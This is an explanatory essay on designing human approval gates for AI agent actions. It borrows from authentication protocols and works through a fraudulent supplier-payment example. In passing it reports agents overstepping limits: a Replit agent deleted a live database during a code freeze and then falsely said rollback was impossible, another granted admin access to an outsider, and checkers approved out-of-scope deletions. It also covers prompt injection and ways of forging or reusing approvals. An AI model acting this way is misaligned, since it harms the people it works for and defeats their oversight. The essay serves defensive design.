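# Applying authentication protocol principles to human approval of high-stakes AI agent actions

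## What a human sign-off has to establish

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, so that its output can send an email, run a command or pay an invoice. Many agent products require a person, the approver, to agree before certain actions. The approval gate is the software outside the agent that holds the action until the approver answers, then carries it out if the approver agrees.

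Banks and websites have long needed to know that a message comes from the customer, that nobody altered it on the way and that nobody is resending an old one. They use authentication protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages that give one party grounds for believing something about another. An approval of an agent's action is also a message, and many of the same methods apply to it. The agent's position complicates this, because the attacker in a login is usually an outsider, whereas the agent asks for the approval, often writes the question, and may itself be mistaken or under someone else's influence.

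### From tool call to approval prompt

Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside systems, a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. When the model picks a tool, a client program sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which acts on them. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients show the inputs before sending them. It leaves the form of the approval prompt to whoever builds the client.

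OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out what happens when a developer marks a tool as needing approval:

1. The run records an interruption and does not execute the tool.
2. The application receives the pending items together with a saved state.
3. The application approves or rejects each item.
4. The run resumes from the saved state, possibly much later if someone has stored it.

The sample code on the same page, which cancels a customer's order, prints the tool's name and approves the action without printing the order number. It is only a demonstration, but it shows how much is left to the developer. The four steps don't specify what the approver sees or what happens to the details between the third step and the fourth.

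Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, analyzed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus, and found that all 21 give people a role in security. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let people set boundaries on files, tools, networks and the like, and 14 let them write policies. These counts are based on public material, so undisclosed mechanisms could change them. The approval prompts tend to give little information. Most show a raw command on a single line, and some ask whether to allow the action without giving any context. Only a few systems explain the risk or show a file before and after the change.

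In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that an automated check would by default replace the prompt for each action in new sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If other vendors follow, people will mostly be approving rare, high-stakes actions, where a deceived approver can do the most damage.

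### Why the agent may be wrong when it asks

An agent can give a false account even when no attacker is involved. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database during a code freeze. Records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. If it had asked a manager to approve a drastic repair at that moment, the manager would have relied on a false premise that nobody had planted. Anthropic describes a milder case from inside the company, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mistake.

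Attackers are a second source of error. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can steer into using its own authority for the outsider's benefit.

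Developers have made such attacks much harder. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in about 3 to 4 percent of attempts in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of these attacks. An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 720 attempts and found no successes against three Claude models under the automated check, compared with a 5.83 percent success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's equivalent.

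These figures describe fixed sets of scenarios. They don't measure the odds of success for an attacker who wants one large payment and can keep trying, and they are of little use in judging the risk from an agent that passes on a forged letter in good faith. An approval step has to handle both cases.

An agent can also be wrong about whom it works for. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) draws on *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team exercise. In one case, an agent reassigned administrative access to an outsider because it had no proof of identity beyond the conversation itself. In another, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but nothing made the confirmation independent of the person who had requested the reset.

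### A payment of 248,000 dollars

An agent that handles invoices for a manufacturer might ask the finance manager to approve a $248,000 payment to a supplier. The agent writes that the supplier's bank account has changed and that production will stop tomorrow without the payment.

A prompt can easily fail to separate three parts of this request. The first is the action, which here is a call to a payment tool. The complete, standardized list of its details (tool, recipient, account number, amount, expiry) is the action record. The second is the agent's account, its own description of what it wants to do, perhaps "pay the supplier's outstanding invoice". The third is the justification, the reason it gives for doing it. The claim about the new bank account looks like a payment detail but belongs to the justification. An action record can show the account number correctly without establishing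 whose bank account it is.

The manager's sign-off could establish up to four things: who approved, what they approved, when, and whether the reason was true. A sample approval in the UT Austin slides covers the first three but has no field for the reason. It contains the identity of the logged-in approver, a fingerprint of the exact action, the time of issue, an expiry fifteen minutes later and a random value that can be used only once. Just before acting, the sample system also checks that the facts the approver relied on are still true. For the supplier payment, this might mean checking that the invoice is still unpaid.

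Three deceptions follow from the example.

In the false approver case, the manager never agreed to the payment. The agent, or whoever influences it, supplies the "yes" or gets it from someone with no authority over payments. Reusing her approval of last month's payment is also a case of this, because nobody agreed to the new one.

If the description is false, the manager agrees to a different action from the one that runs. For example, she reads that $24,800 will go to the supplier's usual account, but the agent's call sends $248,000 to a new one. This can also happen when the prompt is accurate, if the details change between her approval and the payment.

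In the third deception, the agent describes the payment accurately but gives a false reason for it. The right manager sees the correct amount and account number and approves in time, but the supplier never changed banks, or no production line is waiting for the money. The agent may be deceiving her, or it may only be repeating a forged email, as a human clerk might in a payment scam.

### Terms from authentication

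The defenses against a false approver and a false description share a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Establishing who sent a message | The gate checks that the "yes" came from the finance manager. |
| Authorization | Deciding whether someone may do or allow a thing | The gate checks that she may release 248,000 dollars. |
| Digest | A short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if any part of the data changes | One altered digit in the account number produces a different digest. |
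| Digital signature | A value computed from data with a private key, which anyone with the matching public key can check | Her phone signs the digest of the payment, and an auditor can later confirm that her key did so. |
| Nonce | A value that serves only once, so that an old answer cannot work again | The gate puts a fresh random value in this request, and last month's approval does not fit it. |
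| Challenge-response | A check in which the verifier sends a fresh value and accepts only an answer computed from it or matched to it | The gate sends her phone a new value and pays only if the signed answer contains it. |
| Relay attack | An attack in which someone in the middle passes genuine messages between two parties to obtain an answer meant for another use | She answers what she takes for a routine login check, and her answer releases the payment. |
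| Out-of-band | Travelling over a channel separate from the one that carried the request | The agent asks in the company chat, and the gate puts the question to her phone. |
| Channel binding | Making an answer valid only on the particular connection over which the person gave it | Her answer counts on the connection between her phone and the gate, and fails on any other. |

Authenticating a person does not establish that they are authorized to approve an action. An intern can prove who they are and still have no authority to release a payment. A signature proves which data a manager's key signed, but not what her screen displayed when she signed it.

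### The two-part test

Kodathala and colleagues propose a test for any approval of an agent's action. Compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

The independence requirement comes from login security. A second factor, such as a code in addition to a password, helps only if someone who steals the first factor can't also get the second. If a user types both into the same fraudulent page, whoever runs the page has both, and the code adds no protection against them. For an agent, the second factor must be outside the agent's reach, which Kodathala and colleagues define broadly as its memory, every tool it can invoke, every surface it reads or writes, the machine it runs on and any credentials on that machine. A code generator therefore gives no independence if the agent can read the generator's secret key,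 even though it would count as a separate factor for a human login.

The second half comes from European payment rules, which require dynamic linking. This means an approval code is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer sees. Kodathala and colleagues extend this to the whole action.

Their formal definition combines the two halves. If the approver is honest, the probability that any action runs without the approver having approved that specific action must be negligible, even against an attacker with realistic computing power who controls everything within the agent's reach. An action also passes if it falls within the limits of a standing permission that the approver has signed. The definition assumes that every payment goes through the gate and that the gate and the approver's phone are sound, so it does not cover an agent that finds another route to the bank.

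Several familiar designs fail when applied to the supplier payment. If the manager types "yes" in the agent's own chat, the first half fails because the agent can write to that channel. Asking her on her phone puts her answer out of the agent's reach, but if the agent still writes the text, she approves a description rather than the payment itself. A one-time code alone doesn't identify the payment it releases. An approval for a whole session has a related fault, because the agent can use it for a payment she never saw.

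An approval that passes the test rules out a false approver. It also rules out a false description, as long as the manager decides from the action record and not from the agent's account. That is a big condition, and Kodathala and colleagues have no data on how often real people meet it, because their experiments used simulated people and language models as approvers.

The test does not check whether the agent's reason for an action is true. Kodathala and colleagues call their condition necessary rather than sufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows truthfully. In their design, the digest does not include the agent's explanation. If it did, the manager's signature would prove which explanation she had received, which could help an auditor afterwards, but it would not prove that the explanation was true. The fraudulent supplier payment can pass both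 halves of the test, because the manager approved it, her approval names the amount and the account, and the gate pays exactly that amount to that account. To learn whether the supplier has changed banks, someone has to ask a source that the agent does not control.

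## Deciding which actions need approval and from how many people

An approval step that passes both halves of the test can still protect very little if approvers get so many requests that they become used to agreeing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, which still leaves the designer to decide which actions those are.

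### Four tiers

A company can determine an action's tier from how much harm the action would do if it were wrong, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the company has done it before. One workable rule is to assign points for each.

1. Score 0 for small harm, 1 for moderate harm and 2 for severe harm. For payments, a company might put the lines at $1,000 and $10,000.
2. Add 1 if nobody can undo the action, or if nobody has tested the method of undoing it.
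3. Add 1 if the recipient, the target system or the kind of action is new.

| Points | Tier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No prompt | Pay a known supplier $300 |
| 2 | One approver | Pay a known supplier $3,000 |
| 3 | Two approvers | Pay a known supplier $50,000 at its usual account |
| 4 | Two approvers and a delay | Pay $248,000 to an account the company has never used |

The thresholds are illustrative. A few actions should have a fixed tier whatever their score. Changes to the list of approvers, the limits or the gate's software belong in the top tier because they can weaken every later approval.

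The gate should compute the score from the action record and the company's own systems. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to do this. A language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be steered into rating a dangerous action as low-risk. The agent's own description of the action shouldn't affect the score either. The Replit agent wrongly said a rollback wouldn't work, and another agent could make the opposite mistake and call a permanent deletion reversible.

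As a baseline, AWS lets read-only operations run without approval, sends low-risk changes to one reviewer and applies stricter approval to payments, deletions and external messages. Exempting all read-only operations is too permissive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Leaked secrets made up 17 percent of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again. Reading a credential should therefore score as severe and irreversible.

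Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss and 31 percent were easy to reverse. People are more likely to post about disasters, so these shares don't describe ordinary use, but they do suggest that a designer can often make an action safer by making it reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. The agent cannot commit them itself. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in staging for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

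Staging or a tested backup lowers the score by one point and is probably cheaper than adding another approver, but neither can reverse a payment that has already left the bank. When a person must approve an action, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the prompt show whether the action is recoverable.

Written rules also make each decision depend less on who reviews it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers and rate the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Real reviewers may agree more often, but a company shouldn't assume they will.

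### Totals over time

Thresholds on single payments fail if the agent can make many payments. The $248,000 in the supplier example could be split into 250 payments of $992. The first goes to a new account, so it scores two points and needs one approver. After she approves it, the account is no longer new, and the other 249 payments score one point each and run without an approval prompt.

The gate can close this gap by scoring harm on the running total paid to each recipient. The second payment brings the total to $1,984, which counts as moderate harm, and the eleventh brings it to $10,912, which counts as severe. If the gate also treats an account as new for its first month, the second payment needs two approvers and the eleventh has to wait out the delay as well.

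A few details decide whether such a cap holds:

- The total should cover a rolling period, such as 30 days, because a limit that resets at midnight allows two days' worth of payments within minutes.
- It should include requests that are still waiting, or several could each pass the check before any of them counts.
- The company also needs a cap across all recipients and all its agents, since an agent could spread the money over many accounts.

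The same applies to deleted records, emails sent and permissions granted.

Standing permissions need limits too. AWS advises tying each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. But Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A gate shouldn't create standing rules automatically after a run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and is poor evidence of what the person wants in future.

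### How closely people read prompts

The tiers are based on the assumption that people have limited attention for prompts, which a fair amount of evidence now supports. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 the company gave a newer figure of 97 percent. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do push back when asked to approve a whole piece of work.

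A better measure is how many bad requests people approve in a test. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed 11.7 percent of openly destructive commands but 35 percent of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored credentials. They missed the most, 52.5 percent, in a group of commands whose wording did not reveal what they would run. Many also blocked harmless commands. The game's developer cautions that about 34 percent of the commands were threats, far more than at work, and that the time pressure was artificial. Players also knew threats were coming.

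Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own systems.

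*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of those seven. In another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants in this group still approved 46.1 percent of the seven. Fewer prompts did not visibly improve people's judgment, at least in a session this short. Some of the overreach was mild, such as a call to the airport that nearly everyone approved.

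A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. Still, an "ask me" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that wants an agent never to take some action should have the gate block it without asking anyone.

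The share of bad requests that people approved ranged from about a third to 86 percent across these studies. Part of the gap may be because the game's players were looking for threats and Anthropic's testers were not, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. None of these studies covered people approving rare, large payments as part of their own job.

Studies of working developers support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and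 a paid panel, and the answers are self-reported. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so warnings alone may not help much.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, while approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects. Habituation would explain this pattern, but the agents may also have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no measure of the code's quality.

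### The arithmetic of volume

Even a careful approver is likely to approve a bad request eventually if the agent can keep asking. Suppose each bad request has a 5 percent chance of approval. The chance that at least one of n requests gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 14 percent for three requests and 64 percent for 20. The formula assumes that each decision is independent. An approver who became suspicious after the first refusal would do better, and a tired one would do worse. In 2022, for example, someone at Uber eventually accepted one of a string of login prompts.

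The gate should limit requests as well as actions. It can hold similar requests for a while after one refusal, and suspend the agent and alert someone after a few refusals. Claude Code's automated check stops the model and hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A gate for payments should stop the agent long before 20 refusals.

Turan's simulation adds fatigue to the calculation. His simulated reviewer is fully reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. When that number was 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through if the system escalated everything, compared with 42 percent if it escalated 64 percent of actions. Both figures are high because he chose hard cases and a weak filter. His assumption about fatigue directly implies that escalating fewer actions can be safer, so the simulation shows how the effect would work but not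 how large it is in real people.

### Automated review in place of prompts

If people see fewer prompts, software has to check more actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, became the starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. A separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether each action may run. Anthropic hides the agent's text from this model so that the text can't lead it to a bad decision. In that respect, the model is more independent of the agent than a person who relies on the agent's account.

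The best evidence for the change is the study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

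The evidence against relying on automated checkers is that they can approve actions outside the scope of what the user authorized. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on operations tasks and recorded what their checkers allowed. The checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved the deletion.

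The two sets of results can be reconciled because they cover different kinds of actions. Anthropic's testers and auto mode judged commands that were clearly dangerous. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 actions were wrong only because they broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. A coworker who knew whose files they were might have caught the mistake, though the study did not test people on the same actions.

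Stating the rules cut the checkers' miss rates from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Without the rules, stronger models were not consistently better. When the agents received the rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The samples are small, particularly for Claude Code, but writing down a task's limits takes little effort and seems to help more than using a stronger model as the checker.

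Anthropic reports a related weakness in auto mode. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent.

On this evidence, automated review is a good replacement for prompts in the no-prompt tier and for many routine actions above it, if the company writes down the scope. In the two highest tiers, it should be able to block an action but not count as one of the approvers, because it can't verify that a supplier really changed banks if its input contains no relevant information. The gate should also hide the checker's verdict from the approver until she has decided, since seeing that a machine has already cleared the payment may make her less careful.

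### What a second approver adds

Under dual control, no one can complete an action alone. The value of dual control depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. If each misses 30 percent of bad requests and their errors are independent, 9 percent of bad requests (0.3 × 0.3) get past both.

Suppose that a fifth of bad requests come with forged evidence good enough to fool both approvers. Each approver still misses 30 percent overall, so each must miss 12.5 percent of the other bad requests. Together they miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21 percent, so adding the second approver cuts misses by less than a third. Inattention also limits the benefit of a second approver. Two people who each missed 86.4 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, would both miss about 75 percent even if their errors were independent.

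Hospitals have the most data on double-checking. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those (1 percent) got an independent one. In nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. The researchers found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors, and each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, perhaps because they had a reason to check.

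*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review of 13 studies, found not enough evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Few of the studies distinguished independent checks from those in which the first checker influenced the second. The research therefore gives little reason to trust a routine second signature, and it does not show how well an independent check works.

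People who approve the same payment can all make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon but also sent out nearly $894 million of principal. Three people had to handle the payment. According to btw.media, all three believed that one setting was enough to keep the principal inside the bank, but the instructions required three settings. The final warning didn't show the total or that principal would leave the bank. The signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit likewise shared a false view of a transaction in 2025.

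To get something closer to independence, the gate can borrow from the advice in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. The second nurse should check the dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's work. For the supplier payment, this suggests several rules:

- The gate sends the action record to both approvers separately and hides each answer until both have responded.
- The finance manager compares the payment with the invoice, while someone in purchasing checks the account against the supplier's file. The agent must not be able to edit that file.
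- One refusal stops the payment, and the agent can't choose a replacement approver.
- Neither approver benefits from the payment going through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this separation of roles, along with rotating reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue.

These measures take time, which is a good reason to keep the two-approver tiers small.

### Adding a delay

A forged letter that fools one approver can also fool a second who reads it the same afternoon. A delay gives the company time to find out more and weakens the pressure from a claim that production will stop tomorrow.

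UK payment law gives banks a limited version of this power. Banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let the payer's bank hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank can use the time to contact the customer or others, such as the police. Most payments raise no such suspicion and go through as usual.

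The top tier needs a stricter rule, because a good forgery may not arouse suspicion. After both approvals, the gate starts a waiting period and notifies both approvers and someone outside the transaction, such as the head of finance. Any of them can cancel before the period ends. The gate then checks again that the invoice is unpaid and the account details have not changed before it releases the money. One working day would be a reasonable starting point for the supplier payment, since it leaves time to call the supplier on a number already on file.

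This waiting period is separate from the deadline for answering a request. If an approver never responds, the request should expire and the gate should block the action, which is also the usual fallback in AWS's guidance. Silence during the waiting period means something different, because two people have already agreed to the action.

Some actions can't wait a day, such as shutting off access during a break-in. The company can list these emergencies in advance and require a third approver instead of the delay. The agent's justification must not be enough to put an action on that list, or the agent could avoid the delay by calling a false request urgent.

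## Writing an approval request that fits only one action

Once the gate identifies who must approve the $248,000 supplier payment, it sends them a question and waits for the answer. A genuine answer from the right person can still release the wrong payment if that answer would fit more than one question. Protocol designers learned this from a well-known mistake.

### A genuine answer to the wrong question

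In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two parties, Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity over a network where others can read and alter messages. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can read it. Lowe (1995) lists seven messages, four of which only fetch public keys from a server. The other three do the real work:

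1. Alice sends Bob a fresh nonce and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns Alice's nonce along with a fresh nonce of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's nonce, so she takes the second message as proof that he is there. Bob likewise takes the third message as proof that Alice is there. According to *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, Bob should then know that Alice sent the last message and that nobody else knows his nonce. The protocol guaranteed neither, but this went unnoticed for 17 years.

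Lowe's attack starts when Alice opens a session with Mallory, another user of the network, who turns out to be dishonest:

1. Alice sends Mallory a nonce and her name, encrypted for Mallory.
2. Mallory decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob and sends them on. Bob thinks Alice is contacting him.
3. Bob replies with Alice's nonce and his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply but passes it to her unchanged.
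4. Alice recognizes her nonce and assumes the reply came from Mallory. She returns the other nonce, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory now has Bob's nonce, encrypts it for Bob and sends it. Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

The attack works because Bob's reply does not contain his name, so Alice can't tell it from a reply by Mallory. Nobody broke the encryption, and Alice followed every rule. Lowe's fix adds Bob's name, which changes the reply from {Na, Nb} to {Na, Nb, B} in the notation of the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Lowe's fixed version of Needham-Schroder Public Key*. Na and Nb are the two nonces, and B is Bob. Alice expects to hear from Mallory, so she stops when she sees Bob's name. Mallory can't write a substitute reply because he doesn't know Bob's nonce.

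The attack works only if Alice chooses to talk to Mallory. An approver is in a similar position because she expects the agent's requests and is supposed to answer them. If her answer doesn't identify the payment, someone can use it to approve another payment, just as Mallory passed Alice's answer on to Bob.

### What a bare "approve" leaves out

In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham (1996) drew up design rules from failures like this one. Their first rule is that "every message should say what it means", so that its interpretation depends only on its content. A bare "approve" breaks this rule because the gate has to work out its meaning from the previous question, and anyone who can change the order of the questions can change what the manager agreed to. A practical test is whether an auditor who found the answer alone in a log could state in one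 sentence who agreed to what.

Their second rule is that the conditions for acting on a message should be clear enough for a reviewer to judge. If the reply is just "approve", the only condition may be that the word arrived. The conditions for the supplier payment should include that the answer came from someone with authority over payments, arrived in time and has not been used before, and that the invoice is still unpaid.

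Several of their more specific rules also apply:

- If someone's identity matters to the meaning of a message, the message should contain the name. An approval should name the approver, the recipient of the money and the gate. Without the gate's name, an answer meant for the company's test system might release money from the real one.
- Designers should know what they are relying on a nonce or a timestamp to prove. A nonce in the answer shows that the manager answered after the gate asked. It doesn't show whether she answered a minute ago or a month ago.
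- The recipient should be able to tell how the sender encoded a message. If a program simply joins approval number 12 to nonce 345, the result is the same as for approval number 123 and nonce 45.
- A signature on encrypted data is no evidence that the signer knew the contents. The same caution applies to a digest, which looks like a random string to the person whose phone signs it.
- Designers should know whom the protocol trusts, and for what. A bare "approve" in the agent's chat silently trusts the agent to pass on both the question and the answer.

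### The action record

The gate begins by putting the agent's request into a standard form. Otherwise "$248,000", "248000.00" and "248,000 USD" would give three different digests for the same payment. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, requires equivalent actions from different agent frameworks to have identical representations. Giving different actions the same representation is a more dangerous error. For example, if the gate removes leading zeros from account numbers, two different accounts could end up with the same record.

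Kodathala and colleagues give each tool a fixed list of permitted details, each with a type. The gate rejects any call that contains a detail not on the list, and it allows at most one amount and one currency. It also converts file locations to full paths and splits commands into separate parts. These rules prevent the agent from adding something to the action that the record would misrepresent.

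The record for the supplier payment might look like this:

```
{
  "tool": "send_payment",
  "from_account": "operating-usd",
  "recipient": "supplier-0417",
  "recipient_bank": "EXAMPLEBANK",
  "recipient_account": "4407118293",
  "amount": "248000.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "requested_by": "invoice-agent",
  "pay_after": "2026-12-08T15:00:00Z",
  "pay_before": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z"
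}
```

Because the top tier has a one-day delay, the last two lines give the payment a two-hour window on the day after the approvals. If the gate misses the window, it has to request approval again. The record doesn't include the agent's account of the payment or its justification. The gate fills in the recipient's identifier from the company's supplier file, so the agent can't attach a familiar name to an unfamiliar account.

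To compute a digest, software must first turn the record into one exact string of bytes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, does this by fixing the field order, spacing and number format. A function such as SHA-256 then produces a 256-bit digest from those bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 digest.

### The signed answer

The digest identifies the payment but not the occasion on which the manager approved it. The gate therefore combines the digest with details of this particular request and asks the manager's phone to sign the result. H is the digest function, and "canonical" means the standardized string of bytes:

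```
D = H(canonical(action record))

c = H(canonical(purpose, gate, D, approver,
                approval number, nonce, answer-by time))

s = Sign(approver's private key, c)
```

The purpose is a fixed label such as "payment-approval-v1", which prevents the signature from also counting as a login or as consent to something else. The approval number lets the gate find the request, and the nonce makes c different each time, even for an identical payment next month. In a challenge-response check, c is the challenge and s is the response. If the phone uses a passkey, it signs c together with some data of its own.

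Kodathala and colleagues use a similar formula but put the user's identity and the expiry time in the record. Keeping the approver's name out of the record helps when two people must approve. The finance manager and the purchasing officer get different challenges, but both contain the same D, so the gate can easily check that they approved the same payment.

The gate then does the following:

1. It looks up the approval number and checks that the request is still open and the answer is on time.
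2. It rebuilds c from its own stored copy of the record.
3. It checks s with the public key it has on file for that approver, and closes the request to further answers.
4. When both approvals are in and the payment window has opened, it checks again that the invoice is unpaid and the account details have not changed.
5. It marks the approvals as used.
6. It sends the stored payment to the bank.

The fifth step must be indivisible. If two copies of the gate's software both read "approved" before either wrote "used", the company would pay twice. Because the gate marks approvals as used before paying, a crash between the last two steps leaves it unclear whether the payment went out. The gate should then check that approval number with the bank instead of sending the payment again. It should also keep its list of used approvals separate from the agent's saved state. In five of the setups that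 Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier state made an old approval work a second time.

In the last step, the gate makes the payment using the details in its own stored record, never details the agent sends after the approval. If the agent sends details again and they don't match the record, the gate blocks the payment. The agent needs only the approval number and, later, the outcome.

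### Changing one digit

If the last digit of the account number changes, so that 4407118293 becomes 4407118298, about half of the 256 bits in the record's digest will flip. What happens next depends on when the digit changed.

If the agent sends the altered number after the manager has signed, the gate finds that the digests differ and refuses. If someone alters the gate's stored copy instead, the gate rebuilds a different c and the manager's signature does not match it. An attacker who controls the gate could skip both checks.

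If the number was wrong before the gate wrote the record, the digest offers no protection, because every check succeeds for the wrong account.

Kodathala and colleagues measured the benefit with scripted attacks and simulated approvers. Attempts to alter an action after approval or to reuse the approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole run or session. They always failed when the approval contained the action's digest and the gate accepted it only once. One-time codes were no better than session approvals at stopping changes to an action's details. These results follow almost directly from the designs, so they mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. They also show that this part of the problem has a dependable solution, which is unusual in agent security.

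Standing permissions need the same precision. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a manager who approves a payment can also allow similar ones. The gate writes the permission and includes its digest in the value the manager signs. Only details that the permission explicitly frees can vary, such as an amount up to a stated limit, while recipients and accounts must always stay the same. Each permission also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a cap on the total. In the simulation, this option stopped misuse of permissions when the approver was fairly attentive, but misuse through a careless approver rose from 30 to 70 percent because one careless approval also covered all the later uses.

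### Approvals that stay valid too long

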